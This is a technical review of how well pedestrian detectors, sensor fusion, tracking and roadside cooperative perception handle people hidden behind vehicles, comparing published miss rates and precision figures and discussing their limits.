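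The late crosser is seen from the side, which makes detection a little harder, but their running legs make it a little easier. A slow walker who has stopped in front of the truck, unsure whether to go on, is also seen from the side but lacks the running pose, which makes them harder to detect.

### How much the confidence threshold changes

The table shows how much the confidence threshold affects the eight detectors' miss rates. The last two columns give the increase in miss rate, in percentage points, for people whose left ankle is hidden.

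| Detector | Missed, threshold 0 | Missed, 0.25 | Missed, 0.5 | Missed, 0.75 | Ankle gap, 0.25 | Ankle gap, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| F2DNet | 3.6% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 39.5% | 11.7 | 21.2 |
| YOLOv12-X | 5.5% | 18.9% | 27.5% | 51.3% | 32.9 | 39.0 |
| YOLOv12-S | 5.9% | 19.8% | 31.3% | 62.0% | 32.7 | 39.1 |
| YOLOv12-S, trained further on CityPersons | 3.4% | 22.9% | 33.6% | 56.8% | 20.9 | 27.7 |
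| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% | 16.8 | 24.0 |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% | 28.7 | 31.7 |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% | 31.8 | 32.4 |

Raising the confidence threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 widened the gap in miss rates between pedestrians with hidden ankles and other pedestrians for all eight detectors. A team that raises the threshold to stop its car braking for mailboxes therefore increases misses more among people with hidden legs than among others. A higher threshold can also greatly widen the gap between postures. F2DNet missed pedestrians standing with their legs together more often than others, and the difference grew from 2.9 points at a threshold of 0.25 to 10.8 at 0.75.

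The column for a threshold of 0 shows that in most of these misses, the detector drew a box around the person but gave it too low a score. YOLOv12-S with further training put a matching box around more than 96% of the people, but many of those boxes had low scores. Some of the low-scoring matches are chance, because a detector without a threshold covers the picture with boxes. In the others, the software detected the person but discarded the box because its score was below the threshold.

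The table is a poor guide to which detector is best, because Khoshkdahan and colleagues give no counts of false positives and a score of 0.25 from one network doesn't mean the same as 0.25 from another. Cascade R-CNN may have a low miss rate partly because it draws more false boxes.

The detector that Khoshkdahan and colleagues took from Pedestron may also have had an advantage in training. Pedestron's developers train on several large datasets before CityPersons, and Khan and colleagues tested a version trained on EuroCity itself. If Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a similar version, its training data included many of the test images.

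Although MGAN's developers designed it to detect occluded people, it missed the most people at 0.25 and had one of the widest ankle gaps. Its mask for hidden areas improved its CityPersons score for heavily occluded pedestrians, but there is no sign in this experiment that the benefit carries over to pictures from other cities.

### Moving to a new city

The CityPersons and EuroCity scores in the first two tables all come from detectors trained and tested on the same dataset. Khan and colleagues also tested detectors on datasets not used to train them. The table of their results gives scores for heavily occluded pedestrians, and the rows that name the same dataset for training and testing show the ordinary same-dataset results.

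| Tested on | Trained on | LSFM | F2DNet | Pedestron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons | CityPersons | 31.9% | 32.6% | 37.0% |
| CityPersons | EuroCity | 37.8% | 36.4% | 40.9% |
| EuroCity | EuroCity | 23.8% | 28.2% | 33.3% |
| EuroCity | CityPersons | 49.6% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| Caltech | Caltech | 35.8% | 38.7% | 55.3% |
| Caltech | CityPersons | 37.4% | 32.6% | 28.8% |
| Caltech | EuroCity | 33.1% | 41.3% | 29.9% |

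Training on CityPersons and testing on EuroCity doubled LSFM's miss rate for heavily hidden pedestrians, although both datasets show European streets and Khan and colleagues used only daytime images. Training on EuroCity and testing on CityPersons raised it by only 5.9 points. EuroCity covers more countries and has seven times as many training images, so it probably prepares a detector better for unfamiliar streets. On EuroCity, LSFM beat F2DNet when both had trained there, but lost to it by 9.6 points when both had trained on CityPersons. Khan and colleagues conclude that LSFM generalises well, which seems generous.

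Unusually, Pedestron detected heavily occluded pedestrians in Caltech's Los Angeles images far better after training on German images than after training on Caltech itself. Caltech has only 0.32 pedestrians per image, against 6.47 in CityPersons, so it offers few examples of hidden people to learn from. Local data still helped with people in clear view. LSFM's score on Caltech's "reasonable" subset, where lower is better, was 3.1% after local training and 11.7% after training on CityPersons.

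LSFM performed better when trained on EuroCity first and Caltech afterwards than when trained on either alone, scoring 1.0% (reasonable) and 19.5% (heavy). In a related comparison, Khan and colleagues report a reasonable score of 0.87% for LSFM on Caltech, against 0.88% for humans who marked the same pictures, and call it the first pedestrian detector to beat the human baseline. That comparison excludes pedestrians who are less than 65% visible.

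The drop can be larger outside Europe and the United States. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) collected 350 street images in Lagos, Nigeria, and drew boxes around 1,290 pedestrians. A YOLOv8 detector trained on KITTI reached an average precision (1 is perfect) of 0.88 on KITTI's own test images and 0.45 on the Lagos images.

The same design, trained on CityPersons, scored 0.72 on CityPersons and 0.74 in Lagos. Both training sets are largely or wholly German, so training on German streets doesn't by itself explain a failure in Lagos. CityPersons covers 27 cities to KITTI's one and shows denser streets, but the two also differ in camera, size and labelling rules, so Onyenweaku and colleagues rightly claim only that one model transferred better. Their Lagos labels don't record occlusion, so the fall to 0.45 can't be attributed to hidden pedestrians in particular.

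### Remedies that did not travel

On KITTI's test pictures, the YOLOv8 detector missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 27% of largely occluded ones. Onyenweaku and colleagues tried three common remedies and evaluated 81 trained versions of the detector in all:

- **Artificial occlusion** with a grid of blank squares raised average precision on KITTI's hard cases by 0.041. With a different pattern of blank patches on CityPersons, precision fell by 0.004.
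- **Estimated depth** gives the detector a second network's guess at the distance of every pixel. This lowered precision on KITTI's hard cases by 0.012 in the large detector and by up to 0.143 in a small one.
- **Attention** to visible body parts lowered precision on hard cases by 0.055.

Onyenweaku and colleagues report that none of the three improved detection outside the training data, but the evidence is weaker than 81 versions suggests. Of the three, they tested only artificial occlusion on the Lagos pictures. It lowered the KITTI model's score from 0.45 to 0.42 and the CityPersons model's from 0.74 to 0.71, but differences this small could come from random variation between training runs. The attention result comes from a single run of the small detector.

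The artificial occlusion was also mild. The researchers applied it only where more than half of the person remained visible, so it never produced an example like the pedestrian behind the hood. The experiments give good reason not to assume that a gain on one benchmark will appear in another city, but they don't show that stronger versions of these methods are useless.

### A warning that someone is partly hidden

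After estimated depth failed to improve detection, Onyenweaku and colleagues used it to identify which detected pedestrians are occluded, so that the car can treat their positions as less certain. Their method compares two estimates of distance from the same camera image.

One estimate comes from apparent size, because a person twice as far away looks half as tall:

distance = focal length × real height / height of the box in pixels

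The researchers use a real height of 1.83 m, the median that KITTI's boxes imply for fully visible pedestrians. Because the detector draws its box around the whole body, including hidden legs, the distance estimate based on height barely changes when a car hides the legs. The other estimate comes from a depth network, which predicts the distance of each pixel. The method takes the nearest surface inside the box, which is the pedestrian when they are visible but the car's hood when they are behind it.

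In one KITTI image, a visible pedestrian is an estimated 10.5 m away based on apparent size and 10.7 m based on depth, so the estimates agree. For an occluded pedestrian in the same image, apparent size gives 20.8 m and depth gives 13.6 m. The depth estimate is about a third lower, which indicates that something is in front of the person.

To rank pedestrians by how likely they are to be hidden, the program only has to multiply each pedestrian's nearest depth by the height of their box in pixels. A low product indicates occlusion. The focal length and assumed body height are the same for everyone, so they don't affect the order.

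For a randomly chosen pair of KITTI pedestrians, one heavily occluded and one fully visible, this score ranks them correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For partly occluded pedestrians, the figure is 78%. Occluded pedestrians in KITTI also tend to be farther away, so the researchers checked that the score wasn't merely measuring distance. Among pedestrians at similar distances, it still ranked 89% to 93% of the heavily occluded cases correctly, while distance alone did little better than chance. In simulated street scenes, the overall figure fell to 82%.

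The method needs a detection to work on, so it cannot help protect the 27% of largely occluded people whom the detector misses, or a fully hidden pedestrian.

Body height causes another error. If a child 1.2 m tall stands in full view 13.6 m away, apparent size would put the child at 13.6 × 1.83 / 1.2 = 20.7 m. The two distance estimates are then almost exactly those for the occluded adult, so the score can't be used to distinguish the two cases. In a car, this mistake would probably be harmless, since it leads to extra caution around a child.

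A depth network that is wrong by a fixed distance causes more trouble. If it adds 2 m to every estimate, the product varies with the person's distance. Such errors happen in practice because networks trained with one camera position often misjudge distance from another. On the team's own road recording, made with a camera 19 cm above the ground, the score did no better than marking the smallest boxes.

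Onyenweaku and colleagues suggest checking the score without occlusion labels by testing whether it is unrelated to distance among visible pedestrians, as it should be. They haven't tested the method in dense crowds, where the nearest surface in a pedestrian's box may belong to someone else. On a laptop processor, the depth network took more than six seconds per image, so a car would need much faster hardware or a smaller network.

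### Children, wheelchair users, darkness and rain

Earlier research cited by Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors miss children about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults. That figure covers children in general, not hidden ones specifically, but geometry suggests that occlusion widens the gap. The hood in the running example hides everything below 1.14 m, which is the lower 65% of an adult 1.75 m tall. If a child 1.2 m tall stands in the same place, only the top 6 cm of the head shows, and the visible ratio is 0.05. For a wheelchair user whose head reaches 1.3 m, the ratio is about 0.12.

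Both are below 0.2, so the narrower definition of "heavy" leaves them out. A detector could miss every child and wheelchair user behind such a hood and its score would not change. The wider definition includes them, which is a strong reason to use it. CityPersons' full-body boxes also fit wheelchair users poorly, because the boxes have the fixed proportions of a standing person and a wheelchair seen from the side is much wider.

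The results for hidden people mostly leave out darkness and rain. Khan and colleagues excluded EuroCity's night scenes, and Onyenweaku and colleagues used only daytime pictures. Scores are much worse on TJU-Traffic, a dataset with day and night scenes in varied weather. The lowest heavy score that Khan and colleagues list for it is 56.2%, compared with LSFM's 31.9% on CityPersons for the same range of visibility. The reasonable score, 18.7%, is more than twice as high as on CityPersons. Night and bad weather may well contribute, but their effect can't be separated out because the scores combine all conditions and the two datasets differ in their cameras and image sizes.

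## Adding lidar, radar and memory of earlier frames

Almost all the detectors described so far work from single camera images. A robotaxi also has lidar and radar, and it can store what its sensors detected a moment ago. This extra data helps when another sensor has a better view of the person than the camera does, or when the car had a better view earlier.

### What each sensor can pick up

On the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described a case from an intersection in San Francisco. A bus had stopped partly in a Waymo car's lane. When the light turned green, the car began to move around the bus, then slowed and steered wider before a pedestrian came out from behind it. Dolgov at first suspected noise or coincidence, because the car's sensors can't see through a bus. But some lidar pulses had passed under the bus and returned faint, noisy echoes from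 the person's moving feet. The software used these echoes to detect the pedestrian and predict where they would go.

Fortune (2025) reports that Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai showed similar recordings, in which lidar detected people about to enter the road whom the cameras had missed. These recordings show that this kind of detection is possible, but not how often it works, because companies choose which examples to share. The late crosser's feet might be detectable under the truck if its wheels aren't in the way.

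Lidar receives very few echoes through a small gap. Suppose its beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. At 20 m, the beams are 7 cm apart horizontally and 14 cm apart vertically. The late crosser's first visible strip, 25 cm wide and 1.75 m tall, would return about 45 echoes. A pedestrian's two feet, visible under a bus and each 10 cm wide and 20 cm tall, would return about four in total. The number falls with the square of the distance, so at 60 m the whole strip would return only five. *FastBEVFusion* (2026) attributes the trouble lidar-only detectors have with distant, partly hidden objects to this shortage of points.

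For the pedestrian behind the hood, lidar helps mainly by measuring depth. If the hood is 12 m away and the person's chest is 13.5 m away, the jump in distance marks the edge of the body, even when a dark coat blends into a dark car. Darkness and headlight glare don't affect this measurement. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation* (2022) describes networks that use lidar and other sensors to locate a person's joints in three dimensions. Waymo considers this especially useful for partly visible people, such as someone stepping out of a vehicle.

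Radar measures speed directly, but only along the line between the sensor and the object. When the car is 20 m from the truck's front bumper, the late crosser's 3 m/s sideways run brings them closer to the car at only about 0.3 m/s. The car's own motion adds about 8 m/s, which the software has to subtract accurately. The late crosser's echo is also weak compared with that of the metal truck next to them. Someone standing still behind a hood is even harder to detect, because radar can't use movement to distinguish them from the parked car. *DeepFusion* (2022) reports that partly hidden stationary objects are particularly difficult for radar, although its examples were parked cars.

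Thermal cameras record body heat, so they can show a person whom an ordinary camera misses in the dark. *Pedestrian detection in low-light conditions* (Ghari, Tourani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 130 methods, about 48% of which were tested on a single dataset, KAIST, which has 95,000 pairs of colour and thermal images. Body heat doesn't pass through a car's bodywork or ordinary glass, so a thermal camera can't see a pedestrian through a parked car's windows, though an ordinary camera sometimes can.

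Moving a sensor helps much more in some scenes than in others. With the truck's front 20 m away, a sensor mounted 2 m farther forward sees only about 1 cm more of the space in front of the bumper, a distance the runner covers in less than a hundredth of a second. But if the car is creeping past a van at 5 km/h at a corner, the forward sensor reaches the van's edge 1.4 seconds sooner. Raising a sensor makes little difference at a distance. With the hood 10 m away and the pedestrian 1 m behind it, raising the sensor by 50 cm reveals another 5 cm of the body.

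### Early, middle and late fusion

Sensor fusion means combining data from several sensors. *Robust Occluded Object Detection in Multimodal Autonomous Driving* (2026) groups fusion methods by the stage at which they combine the data.

Early fusion combines the data before detection. PointPainting, for example, finds each lidar point's position in the camera image and attaches the label that an image network gave that pixel, such as "person" or "car". This requires accurate alignment between the lidar and the camera. An error of 1° shifts the labels by 17 cm at a distance of 10 m, so most of the points on the late crosser's 25 cm strip could receive the label "truck". Points can be mislabeled even with perfect alignment, because a lidar on the roof may detect a pedestrian's waist over a car hood that blocks a lower camera's view. The points on the waist then receive the label "car".

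In middle fusion, a separate network first extracts features from each sensor's data. The system then combines the features, often on a top-down grid of the ground. Dolgov describes separate encoders of this kind in Waymo's system. Combining features at this stage can let faint evidence from several sensors add up before any threshold removes it.

Late fusion merges the finished detections from each sensor. It is less sensitive to misalignment but loses weak evidence. If each detector discards detections that score below 0.5, the pedestrian behind the hood, who scores 0.4 with both camera and lidar, is dropped before the merge.

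When a blocked sensor detects nothing, it can mislead the combined system. *Detecting Darting Out Pedestrians With Occlusion Aware Sensor Fusion* (Palffy, Kooij and Gavrila, 2023) addresses this problem with radar and a stereo camera, which estimates depth from two lenses. The system uses the camera to map the areas that parked vehicles hide, and sets a lower expected number of detections for those areas. For a pedestrian in clear view, the expected average is 1 camera detection and 1.5 radar detections per update, compared with 0.1 and 0.3 for a pedestrian behind a vehicle.

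Suppose the system starts with a 50% probability that someone is behind a parked car, and the camera then detects nothing in five frames. If the number of detections follows a Poisson distribution, each empty frame multiplies the odds by exp(−expected detections). With one expected detection per frame everywhere, the odds fall from 1 to exp(−5) = 0.007, a probability of 0.7%. With 0.1 expected detections per frame behind the car, the odds fall only to exp(−0.5) = 0.61, a probability of 38%.

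### How much fusion helps with hidden people

Palffy and colleagues made 501 recordings of pedestrians behind parked vehicles to test a system that combines sensor fusion with a map of hidden areas. When people walked out, the system reached a 50% probability of a pedestrian being present an average of 0.26 seconds sooner than the camera alone. A car at 30 km/h travels 2.2 m in that time. Fusion without the map was 0.15 seconds slower than the complete system, so more than half the gain depended on knowing where the view was blocked.

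The gain was 0.30 seconds behind cars but only 0.12 seconds behind vans. Palffy and colleagues suggest that radar signals have more trouble traveling under a van because it is longer. A long truck would presumably reduce the gain further. The team searched only the first 14 m in front of the car, so the experiment doesn't cover faster approaches, in which the car has to react from farther away.

The Belgian research institute imec reports a larger figure for scenes at dusk or night with occlusion and many pedestrians or cyclists. In imec's *Radar and video*, the tracking delay is 725 milliseconds with a camera alone, 696 with late fusion and 411 with its own "cooperative" fusion. At 30 km/h, a car travels 2.6 m in the time that cooperative fusion saves over the camera alone. Late fusion saved only 29 milliseconds, which fits the idea that it discards weak evidence too soon.

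FAOD, the detector in *Robust Occluded Object Detection in Multimodal Autonomous Driving*, estimates how visible each area is. Where one sensor's view is poor, FAOD fills in the features with information from a sensor with a better view. The table shows average precision on nuScenes at three levels of visibility. These levels combine the visible share of the image box with the share of expected lidar points.

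| Visible ratio | Best earlier method tested | FAOD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | 70% | 71% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 58% | 63% |
| Below 0.25 | 46% | 53% |

The paper's headline gain of 8.75 points for the most hidden objects is over the average of four earlier methods, and the gain over the best of them is 7 points. The scores cover all types of object, including cars, so the gain for pedestrians could be larger or smaller. FAOD also assumes that the sensors are precisely aligned, but vibration and temperature changes can shift them in a real car. The largest version takes 95 milliseconds per frame. The smallest takes 41 milliseconds but is several points less accurate.

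*CAMF-Det* (Jiang, Gu and Li, 2026) makes a similar case for modelling occlusion explicitly in drone-based detection, where trees often hide objects from above.

*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) simulates degraded sensors by covering camera images with dirt patterns and deleting random lidar points. Good results in tests like these don't necessarily carry over to pedestrians hidden behind a truck, which blocks the camera and the lidar together.

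### Training a camera with lidar

Developers can also use lidar in training and leave it off the finished car. Zhang, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a camera-based detector this way, and it also combines information from several video frames. It scored 38.7% on its benchmark's detection measure. That score covers nearby road users in general, so it doesn't measure how many occluded pedestrians the detector finds. The detector processed 26.2 frames per second, or one every 38 milliseconds, in which time a car at 30 km/h travels 32 cm.

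*DA-T3D* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also transfers lidar's accurate geometry to a camera detector that uses earlier frames. It does this through knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another that has better information. The paper reports an average precision of 46.7% on nuScenes. The 8-point difference from 38.7% can be used to rank the detectors only if both ran on the same benchmark.

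Lidar supervision can improve a network's distance estimates from camera images, but it doesn't add to what the camera records. In Dolgov's example, the cameras had no usable view of the pedestrian behind the bus, and a camera-only car would also have lacked the echoes from the pedestrian's feet.

### Tracking someone behind a truck

A self-driving car can keep track of a person it has already detected after they disappear from view. Waymo (2021) gives the example of another car that overtakes a slow truck on a freeway and becomes hidden behind it. Before changing lanes, the system remembers that the hidden car might still be there.

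The late crosser could be a similar case. Suppose the truck is 8 m long and 2.5 m wide, and the road to its left is empty. The approaching car may then see the runner there before the truck blocks the view. If the runner reappears when the car is 20 m from the truck's front, the truck has hidden them for about 1.4 seconds.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets out a tracking procedure that repeats for every frame:

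1. **Predict.** The tracker moves each person forward at their last estimated speed. At ten frames per second, the late crosser's predicted position moves 30 cm per frame, or 4.2 m in 1.4 seconds.
2. **Match.** The tracker compares the new detections with the predictions. It considers only detections within a certain distance of a prediction, called the gate, and chooses the combination of pairs with the lowest total cost.
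3. **Update.** A matched detection corrects the person's position and speed. If a track has no match, the tracker keeps the prediction, increases its uncertainty and lowers the track's survival score.

The usual tool for predicting and updating is a Kalman filter, which calculates the uncertainty along with the position. If the person keeps a constant but imperfectly known speed, the uncertainty after t seconds is

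position uncertainty = √(initial position uncertainty² + (speed uncertainty × t)²)

Suppose the late crosser's position was known to within 0.2 m and their speed to within 0.4 m/s, both as standard deviations. The position uncertainty grows to 0.45 m after one second, 0.82 m after two and 1.2 m after three. If they reappear after 1.4 seconds, 0.5 m from the predicted position, and the new detection is accurate to 0.2 m, the filter gives the detection about 90% of the weight and moves the track 0.45 m towards the detected position.

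People also change speed while they are out of sight. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSight*, measured the effect by removing visible road users from the nuScenes labels, extrapolating their movement and comparing the result with their real positions. For pedestrians, they fitted this formula to the 90th percentile of the error, in metres:

error = 0.264t + 0.146vt + 0.177at²

Here v is the person's last known speed and a is the size of their acceleration. For someone running steadily at 3 m/s, the error is 0.7 m after one second, 1.4 m after two and 2.1 m after three. An acceleration of 1 m/s² would add 1.6 m by the third second. By then the car's estimate places the person roughly in front of the truck, but is too imprecise to show whether they are about to enter the car's lane.

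### Deleted and mismatched tracks

Trackers commonly delete a track after a fixed number of frames without a match. With a limit of ten frames at ten frames per second, the tracker would delete the late crosser 0.4 seconds before they reappeared. If estimating their speed again took 0.3 seconds, a car at 30 km/h would travel 2.5 m in that time. The car would also lose the warning that someone was about to come out, which it could have used to slow down.

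*Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024) describes an alternative, used in a tracker called SimpleTrack, that keeps a track if even a low-scoring detection matches it. This helps with the pedestrian behind the hood, who may score just below the threshold in every frame, but not with a pedestrian behind a truck, who isn't detected at all.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Immortal Tracker*, went further and kept predicting an object's position for as long as it was out of sight, instead of deleting its track. They found that early deletion was the main cause of identity switches, in which an object gets a new identity or takes over another object's. Their method avoided 96% of the switches that early deletion caused among vehicles. The benefit is probably smaller for pedestrians, who can stop or turn back much more abruptly. If the late crosser turns back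 behind the truck, the tracker would still predict a pedestrian in the car's lane.

A wrong match can be worse than a deleted track. Suppose a second pedestrian, walking more slowly, comes out from in front of the truck just before the runner does. If the gate is three standard deviations wide, it has grown from about 0.85 m to 1.9 m while the runner was hidden, so the walker may well fall inside it. The tracker could then give the walker the runner's identity and stop predicting that anyone else will come out, even though the runner is still behind the truck.

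*Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests two ways to keep track of pedestrians who cross paths. The tracker can spread its update over several possible matches until the situation is clearer, or it can compare colours and textures as well as positions. In *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), the tracker stores a description of each person's appearance and later recognises them using a network designed for partly hidden people. Comparing appearances is difficult when only the late crosser's arm and leg are back in view. *Vision-based Perception System for Automated Delivery Robot-Pedestrians Interactions* (2025) notes that long occlusions cause frequent mismatches even with such methods.

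Experiments outside driving show how difficult this is in crowds. At the entrances to a football stadium, the system in *GateTrace* matched 103 of 129 crossings by clearly visible people (80%) but only 40 of 138 by people who were mostly obscured (29%). In *Human-Aware Target Tracking and Navigation*, Gupta, Gideon and colleagues (2026) built a robot that follows one person and, when it loses sight of them, uses a map to predict where they have gone. It found the person again in 71.4% of major occlusions, which lasted up to 7 seconds. A car approaching a crossing at 30 km/h has too little time to search the way a robot moving at walking pace can.

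### Networks trained to remember

A detector can also learn to use earlier frames without a separate tracker. In principle, it can combine weak evidence from several frames, such as a head that appears in the same place above a car's hood each time. But ordinary training also teaches it to stop reporting pedestrians once they are fully hidden. Since nuScenes discards the labels of fully hidden objects, a network that keeps reporting a hidden pedestrian is penalized for a false alarm.

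Papais and colleagues restored those labels and filled in missing positions by interpolation and extrapolation. About 30% of the boxes in the extended dataset show road users with no direct lidar or radar return. They then changed a camera-based driving network, SparseDrive, to make two sets of estimates. It makes one by predicting where remembered road users are now, without using the new images, and the other from the new images. For each road user, the network uses whichever estimate has the higher confidence.

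BeyondSight reached an average precision of 0.249 for hidden road users, compared with 0 for the original SparseDrive. This gain required both the extended labels and the new design. Training SparseDrive on the extended labels raised its score to only 0.021, and adding the main memory components without those labels left it at 0. For visible road users, BeyondSight scored 0.421, slightly above SparseDrive's 0.415.

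Performance got worse the longer someone was hidden:

| Time out of sight | Hidden road users kept | Predictions that matched nobody hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 62% | 85% |
| 2–4 seconds | 53% | 89% |
| 4–6 seconds | 35% | 98% |

In the first two seconds, there were nearly six false predictions for every correct one, and after four seconds there were 49 for every correct one. Many of the false predictions probably had low scores, so a confidence threshold would remove some of them, but it would also remove some correct ones. A car that braked for every remembered person would move through a city very slowly.

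Papais and colleagues also selected 600 samples in which a hidden road user came near the car's planned path. On these, the collision rate of the plans fell from 0.163% to 0.08%. That is about one collision falling to half a collision, averaged over several time horizons, so the drop could easily be chance. The researchers only compared the network's plans with recorded drives and never used them to control a car. BeyondSight ran at six frames per second on a consumer graphics card, and a car at 30 km/h travels 1.4 m between frames.

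The scores combine pedestrians with vehicles and other road users, and the reconstructed labels assume fairly smooth movement. The benchmark does not cover sudden stops and turns behind an obstruction. *iSEE* (2026), which tests another form of memory, reports that even in simulated scenes, the predicted position sometimes stays still while the hidden object moves, and sometimes moves while the object stays still. A pedestrian who hesitates in front of the truck could cause the second kind of error.

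### People the car has not seen before

None of these forms of memory helps with a person the car has never detected. If a second truck had hidden the road to the left, the car would have no track for the late crosser, so the planner would have no predicted position to avoid.

According to Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting them. In an earlier San Francisco collision, reported by Gizmodo, a Waymo car waited at a four-way intersection for a large truck to pass, then drove into a cyclist following close behind the truck. Waymo said the truck had hidden the cyclist, and that the car braked heavily once the cyclist was fully visible.

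## Using roadside sensors and reflected signals to see behind obstacles

A car has two ways to learn about a person it has never had in view. First, a sensor in a better place, such as a lidar on a signal pole or on another car, can detect the person and send the car a message. Researchers call this sharing of sensor data cooperative perception. It uses V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") radio, which connects vehicles with one another, with roadside equipment and with phones. Second, the car's own radar can pick up an echo that travels around the obstacle by bouncing off a wall or a parked vehicle.

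### From a signal pole to the car

A lidar on a pole at the far side of the crossing has a clear view of the space in front of the truck. When the car is 20 m back, its own sensors first detect the late crosser about 11 cm before the pedestrian passes the truck's corner. The roadside lidar detects the pedestrian along the whole 2.5 m width of the truck's front, so it can warn the car about 0.8 seconds earlier, minus the time the message takes to arrive.

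Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CoInfra*, describe a working system at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They mounted 14 sensor nodes on light poles, about 7.5 m above the ground, each with a lidar, two cameras, a small computer and a 5G modem. A detection goes through five steps:

1. **Detect.** The computer on the pole finds and tracks road users, typically ten times a second.
2. **Timestamp.** It marks each result with the moment of measurement, using a clock that agrees with those on the other poles.
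3. **Place on a shared map.** It converts a position relative to the pole into map coordinates, which requires the exact position and angle of every sensor.
4. **Transmit.** The modem sends the results to a central server.
5. **Merge.** The server combines the results from all the poles and broadcasts them to connected cars, which work out where each person is relative to themselves.

The server has to decide how long to wait for slow messages. Ning and colleagues calculate a waiting time for each pole from its recent delays and use the longest:

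waiting time = average delay + n × standard deviation

Suppose eight poles have independent, normally distributed delays, each with an average of 100 ms and a standard deviation of 25 ms. With n = 2, the server waits 150 ms, and all eight messages arrive in time in 83% of cases. With n = 3, it waits 175 ms, and all eight arrive in time in 99% of cases. The longer wait is worthwhile here because the late crosser covers only 7.5 cm in the extra 25 ms.

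Suppose the total delay, from measurement to the car's planner, is 0.3 seconds. At 3 m/s, the late crosser is then 0.9 m from the reported place. They may already be in the car's lane when the reported position is still in front of the truck. The timestamp allows the car to correct for this:

present position = reported position + speed × delay

If the reported speed is wrong by 0.4 m/s, the corrected position is still off by 12 cm. If the runner stopped just after the measurement, the correction puts them 0.9 m too far ahead. Even with this delay, the car receives data on the runner half a second, or about 4 m of driving, before its own sensors could detect them.

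Ning and colleagues also tested how much the poles added to a self-driving vehicle's own sensors at a roundabout. In the most demanding scenarios, the vehicle alone perceived every road user who could come into conflict with it in 33% to 46% of critical frames. With the poles, this rose to 86% to 100%. These figures cover all types of road users, so the gain for pedestrians alone may differ.

### Raw data, features or finished detections

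Sensors in different places can share raw data, features extracted from it, or finished detections, the same three stages at which a single car can combine data from its own sensors. *FocalComm* (Shenkut and Bhagavatula, 2025) describes the usual trade-off. Raw data preserves everything but needs a lot of bandwidth, finished detections need little but lose information, and features are a compromise.

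Uncompressed features can take more bandwidth than raw data. A lidar scan of 100,000 points, with four four-byte numbers per point, takes 1.6 MB. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (Yazgan, Mueller and Zoellner, 2026) starts from a feature map of 48 × 128 cells with 256 numbers each, which takes 6.3 MB. Sending that map ten times a second takes about 500 megabits per second for a single sender. A list of 50 detected road users, at 40 bytes each, takes only 2 KB.

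Yazgan and colleagues compressed the features to 1.87 KB, which is smaller than that list. Their program sends a coarse version of the whole feature map and adds fine detail only in the areas where that detail is predicted to help detection most. They tested it on DAIR-V2X, a Chinese dataset in which a car and a roadside unit record the same intersection. Average precision at a strict IoU threshold of 0.7 was 60%, compared with 58% for the uncompressed features and 57% when the program selected the detailed areas at random.

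Limited bandwidth is therefore a weaker reason for sending only finished detections than it used to be. But these scores are for vehicles. The program favours areas with strong features, so a pedestrian who returns only a few lidar points could end up in the coarse part of the map.

### How much sharing helps to detect pedestrians

In *UrbanIng-V2X*, Chandra Sekaran, Geisler and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic at three intersections in Ingolstadt, Germany, with two cars and up to three sensor poles at each. They trained lidar detectors on data from two of the intersections and tested them on data from the third. The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

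| What the cars and poles share | Pedestrians | Cars and vans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 40.9% |
| Finished detections | 0.8% | 24.6% |
| Raw lidar data | 3.5% | 41.1% |
| Features (best of five methods) | 4.6% | 47.6% |

Sharing features raised the pedestrian score more than sixfold, to 4.6%, which is still too low to be useful on the road. Part of the problem is that the test intersection was not in the training data. One of the five feature-sharing methods scored 13.1% for pedestrians when it was trained on data from all three intersections, but only 3.3% to 7.4% when the test intersection was left out. A city would probably have to collect training data at many intersections before it could rely on such a system.

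Sharing finished detections barely improved pedestrian detection and made vehicle detection much worse. Chandra Sekaran and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of matching detections from different sensors. If a car and a pole-mounted sensor report positions a metre apart for the same person, the merged list can include that person twice.

Results on V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with two cars and two roadside units, are more encouraging. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, cite published results in which sharing features raised the average score for vehicles, pedestrians and trucks from 21.2% to 35.8%. Their retrained version of the same detector scored 64.8% for vehicles but only 23.4% for pedestrians. They believe a second viewpoint helps more with pedestrians and trucks than with cars, but they didn't test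 their detector without sharing, so they didn't directly measure the gain for pedestrians.

Zhao and colleagues found that one roadside unit raised the score for detecting cars on DAIR-V2X from 68.5% to 75.6%, but they tested no other type of road user. Shenkut and Bhagavatula consider pedestrians understudied in this field and knew of only one public real-world dataset, V2X-Real, with enough pedestrian labels. None of these scores separates pedestrians the car could see for itself from those it couldn't, although detecting the hidden ones is the main reason to share data.

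Errors in position and timing reduce the benefit. When Yazgan and colleagues added random errors with standard deviations of 0.5 m in position and 0.5° in heading to the DAIR-V2X data, average precision at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 74% to about 65%. In simulated traffic, a 200 ms delay lowered it from 96% to 83%.

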